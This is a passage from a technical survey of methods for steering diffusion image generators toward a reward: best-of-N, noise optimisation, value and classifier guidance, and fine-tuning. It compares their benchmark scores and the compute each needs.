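| Ordinary sampling | 0.00 | 42.6% | 7.1 |
| Best four of five | 0.18 | 45.3% | 8.8 |
| Universal guidance (reward gradient) | 0.33 | 35.5% | 58.4 |
| LiDAR | 0.38 | 47.8% | 13.4 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.51 | 51.1% | 8.1 |

Gradient guidance raised the reward but lowered the GenEval score, a typical sign of reward hacking. Best-of-N Guidance has a smaller advantage for a user who wants a single image. With HPSv2 as the reward, the best of its four images scored 0.288, compared with 0.287 for plain best-of-4.

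*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends exact weights to combinations of several models, such as "likely under this model but not under that one", with an optional reward tilt. Using 100,000 particles per model, Mattar and Freedman produced samples that closely matched the exact answer for two-dimensional Gaussians. On MNIST digits, they used 50 particles per model and judged the results by eye. To steer, they also run each particle to the end of sampling at many intermediate steps to find its reward.

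With a single model and no fresh noise, each particle's endpoint is fixed from the start, so steering amounts to reweighting finished samples and the one-in-55 problem applies in full. The paper doesn't test the method on a modern image generator or compare it with fine-tuning, so the method is some way from practical use.

### Optimising the starting noise

A noiseless sampler turns each starting noise x_T into one image g(x_T). Tilting the images is then the same as tilting the noise:

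p*(x_T) ∝ p_Gauss(x_T) exp(r(g(x_T))/α)

Drawing the starting noise from this distribution would produce the exact tilted distribution. Noise optimisation is a simpler method that starts from a random x_T and follows the reward gradient toward one that gives a higher reward, with a penalty for leaving the region where Gaussian noise normally lies.

Optimising the starting noise produces a peak of the distribution instead of a sample from it. For example, with a generator g(x) = x, a reward of x and the Gaussian log density as the penalty, every starting noise ends at 1/α, so the average is correct but no variety is left. Stopping early keeps some variety but leaves α undefined.

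Each update also backpropagates through the generator, so the method is most practical for generators with one or a few steps. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, move this work into training. Their method, HyperNoise, trains a LoRA copy of the generator to output a shift f(x_T), and the frozen generator then starts from x_T + f(x_T). At α = 1 the loss is

L = E[½‖f(x_T)‖² − r(g(x_T + f(x_T)))]

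The exact KL divergence in noise space has two more terms, Tr J − log |det(I + J)|, where J is the Jacobian of f. Eyring and colleagues drop them and prove that the error is at most d(−log(1 − L_f) − L_f), where d is the number of values in the noise and L_f < 1 limits how fast f can change. With 16,000 values, the bound is about 0.8 nats for L_f = 0.01 but 86 nats for L_f = 0.1, so it guarantees little unless f changes very slowly.

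The remaining term is a transport cost on the noise, like the one Mammadov and colleagues use for their Wasserstein-tilted target. In the example with reward −x²/2 and α = 0.25, minimising the simplified loss gives a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.20. HyperNoise is therefore exact when the best shift is constant, but too concentrated when the best map has to shrink the noise.

It still works well. The table shows GenEval results for SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator. ReNO is the noise-optimisation method, and in prompt optimisation a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

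| Method | GenEval | Counting | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70% | 64% | 0.2 |
| HyperNoise | 75% | 71% | 0.3 |
| Prompt optimisation | 75% | 82% | 95 |
| Best-of-N | 79% | 72% | 15 |
| ReNO | 81% | 74% | 30 |

HyperNoise recovers about half of ReNO's gain in a hundredth of the time. Fine-tuning the generator directly with LoRA on the same rewards lowered the GenEval score to 67%. That baseline seems to have had no penalty for deviating from the base model, so the difference in results may come more from the penalty than from where the LoRA weights are applied.

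### Learned values and classifiers

Another kind of helper network predicts the value of a noisy sample, and the gradient of that prediction guides sampling. With the stitched value network, guidance does not have to backpropagate through the generator's later layers, the decoder and the full reward network. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this cut time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and memory from 56 to 26 GB, while the HPSv2 score rose from 0.335 to 0.348.

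Kim points out that this network learned from dataset images with an empty prompt. At high noise, x_t says little about the finished image, so the gradient follows the average reward in the dataset instead of the average for the user's prompt. VaLoP therefore takes one trial step to a less noisy sample, at 0.6 of the current noise level, evaluates the value network there and carries the gradient back through the step. VaLoP-Fast replaces the backward pass through the generator with a small trained network, which works for all the rewards tested. Kim's results for the same generator, with HPSv2 as the reward, are:

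| Guidance | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 69.4% | – |
| DPS | 0.361 | 71.1% | 54.5 |
| Stitched value network | 0.366 | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 72.6% | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 70.2% | 15.4 |

The stitched network raised the reward but lowered the GenEval score, whereas VaLoP did not lower it. Both methods estimate the expected reward instead of the value function, so neither produces the exact tilted distribution when the tilt is strong.

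Oertell, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance*, avoid this limitation by learning the whole distribution of the final reward. A small classifier reads x_t and predicts the probability p_k that the reward will fall in each of several bins, with centres r_k. The value at any α is then

V_t(x_t) = α log Σ_k p_k exp(r_k/α)

The predicted probabilities don't depend on α, so the user can change it without retraining.

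A classifier trained only on the base model's samples would be unreliable on the unusual samples that guidance produces. Oertell and colleagues therefore train the classifier in rounds. In each round, they run the guided sampler to a random time, let the base model finish the image, record the image's reward and refit the classifier on all the data so far. They prove that the output converges to the tilted distribution if the classifier learns well enough on this growing dataset. Sampling takes about as long as with the base model.

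### When training uses less computation

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' Adjoint Matching run gives a break-even point for fine-tuning. It used 100 forward and 60 backward passes for each of 40,000 training images. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each image takes the equivalent of 220 forward passes, or 5.5 ordinary samples of 40 steps. The whole run then takes as much compute as 220,000 ordinary samples.

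Best-of-16 adds 15 samples to every output. Training therefore uses less computation after about 14,700 outputs. The same arithmetic gives the break-even point for other methods:

| Inference-time method | Extra samples' worth of compute per output | Outputs until training uses less |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-gradient guidance at every step | 2 | 110,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 3 | 73,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 15 | 14,700 |
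| Best-of-64 | 63 | 3,500 |

These figures assume that one training run is enough, that the fine-tuned model uses as many sampling steps as the base model, and that decoding and scoring images take no compute. A sweep of nine runs would raise the break-even point against best-of-16 to 132,000 outputs. With one run, counting each backward pass through the frozen base model as one forward pass instead of two lowers it to 12,000. A slow reward network favours training, since best-of-16 would have scored about 235,000 images by the original break-even point and Adjoint Matching only 40,000.

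Best-of-16 and fine-tuning can differ in quality even at equal compute, because best-of-16 cannot move more than 1.84 nats from the base model, while a fine-tuned model can move much further and become better or worse. Quality is simpler to judge for the company with the apples, since each image either passes the count or fails. If 20% of its images are correct, drawing until one passes adds an average of four samples per output, so a training run that uses as much compute as 220,000 samples would break even after 55,000 outputs. At a success rate of 1%, it would break even after about 2,200, provided that training could find enough correct images to learn from. The run would also have to use a method that needs only reward values, because Adjoint Matching needs a gradient and the count doesn't provide one.

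### Comparisons with fine-tuned models

Few papers compare the two approaches on the same generator. Hwang and colleagues do, testing NoiseTilt against MixGRPO, a version of FLUX fine-tuned by policy gradients. With 25 generator calls per image, NoiseTilt had the higher PickScore, the reward it targeted (22.2 against 21.7). MixGRPO did better on the other four measures, including ImageReward (0.76 against 0.53) and the aesthetic score (6.5 against 5.8), though it may have been trained on some of them. Even with 500 calls, NoiseTilt beat MixGRPO on only one of those four. Applying NoiseTilt to the fine-tuned model, again with 500 calls, gave the best result on every measure, including a PickScore of 25.5.

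The stitched value paper also allows a rough comparison of guidance and fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Guidance with the value network reached 0.348 on HPSv2 and took 16.5 seconds per image. DRaFT-1 with a stitched value network reached the same HPSv2 score and a higher ImageReward (1.47 against 1.22) after 94.8 GPU-hours of training. On comparable GPUs, guidance could generate about 20,700 images in that time. The fine-tuned model was also trained on a CLIP reward and at 512 pixels, so the match in HPSv2 is partly a coincidence.

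### Changing the reward per request

With best-of-N, a user can switch from an aesthetic score to an apple counter between two prompts. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) and *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) both point out that a fine-tuned model needs another training run when the reward changes. Methods with trained helpers are less flexible than best-of-N because a new reward usually needs a new value network or classifier, though these take far less training than a generator.

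Some methods fine-tune once and adjust the result while sampling. *DeRaDiff* (2026) reports that one preference-training run on SDXL takes 336 GPU-hours, so testing five strengths separately would take 1,680. It trains a single model and changes the effective strength during sampling, which requires two forward passes per step instead of one. Cheng and colleagues found that mixing fine-tuned models in this way gave a better trade-off between text alignment and aesthetics than either gradient guidance or a search over candidates. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses the difference between a smaller model and its fine-tuned version to guide a stronger generator, so one training run can serve several models.
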